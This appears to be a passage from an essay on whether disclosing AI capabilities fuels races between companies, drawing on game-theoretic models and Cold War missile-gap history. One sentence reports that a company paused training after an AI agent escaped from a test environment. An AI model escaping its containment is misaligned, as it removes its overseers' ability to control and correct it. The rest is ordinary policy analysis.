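Visibility into AI progress mainly affects how hard rival companies race. For rival states, the most dangerous case is the second row of the table, where a government learns that another country's AI research is accelerating. It may expect a large shift in power and fear that no promise made now will hold afterwards. In Bas and Coe's model, a state with good information attacks at that point. Secrecy is also dangerous. American analysts who could not see Soviet factories imagined hundreds of bombers. In Debs and Monteiro's model, openness prevents war by deterring a state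 from starting a programme, but AI companies started long ago and have said publicly that they intend to continue.

### Does disclosure feed the race?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that openness about safety methods and a developer's goals was plausibly good. He thought openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer with a comfortable lead can spend six months on a safety measure, but one whose rivals are close behind may lose the race by doing so.

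Bostrom's argument depends on disclosure narrowing the gap between rivals. Publishing a method narrows it directly. Rivals can see from a published score how far behind they are, which may make them work harder, but they don't learn from it how to catch up.

In a summary of their race model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that leading AI companies regularly publish results on capabilities and still invest in safety, which the model of Armstrong and colleagues would not predict. They attribute this to uncertain progress, which keeps decisiveness low, and conclude that openness about capabilities helps at least in the early stages of a race. They also caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

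AI may be moving out of the stage in which the findings support openness. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another and AI then doubles the leader's pace but not the laggard's. After a year, the leader will have done two years' work at the old pace and the laggard one, so the lead will have grown from three months' work to fifteen. Small leads would then matter a great deal. If AI doubles both companies' pace, the laggard can close a three-month gap in six weeks, and the lead becomes less secure. METR's finding about Anthropic does not show which of these is happening, because it covers only one company.

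Disclosure can also help rivals hold back together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm continues its restraint because it can see the other's. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and Kaplan answered twelve days later by sharing Anthropic's data "in kind". This resembles the small reciprocal steps that Jervis recommended, but the companies exchanged information, not restraint. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. Such a pause is better evidence of good faith, but competitors can match it only if they can see when it starts and ends.

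### Where the comparison with states fails

States arm against each other because no authority stands above them, whereas the US government can order two American AI companies to disclose the same things or to stop development. The companies also cannot invade each other, so the reasoning about preventive war applies only to governments. Companies in different countries are more like states, since no regulator covers both.

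Companies compete for customers and investors, so their reasons to boast and to hide differ from those of states. A company gains by showing what its product can do and loses by showing how it works, so the public can expect plenty of news about capabilities and much less about methods or failures. Companies have reason to exaggerate, as Khrushchev did about Soviet missiles, but customers can try a company's products and check its claims.

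AI capabilities also change faster than nuclear arsenals. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year, so a year-old figure is almost useless. American and Russian officials last exchanged data under New START in September 2022, and analysts could still base reasonable estimates on those figures years later.

It is harder to show strength in AI without giving it away than it is with most weapons. A photograph of a missile silo does not help a rival build a missile, but an accurate description of a training method may be very valuable to a rival with enough chips. Because software can be copied, a rival that steals a finished model can catch up overnight without repeating the work.

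Finally, AI has no countable unit like the missile launcher. Perplexity scores depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, so scores from different companies are hard to compare. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily solve this with a shared test set, but GPT-4o and o3 would still get similar scores. During the missile gap, the agencies argued over what to count, and satellite photographs eventually settled how many launchers there were. Better access to AI companies would produce more data, but people would still disagree about which numbers show who is ahead.
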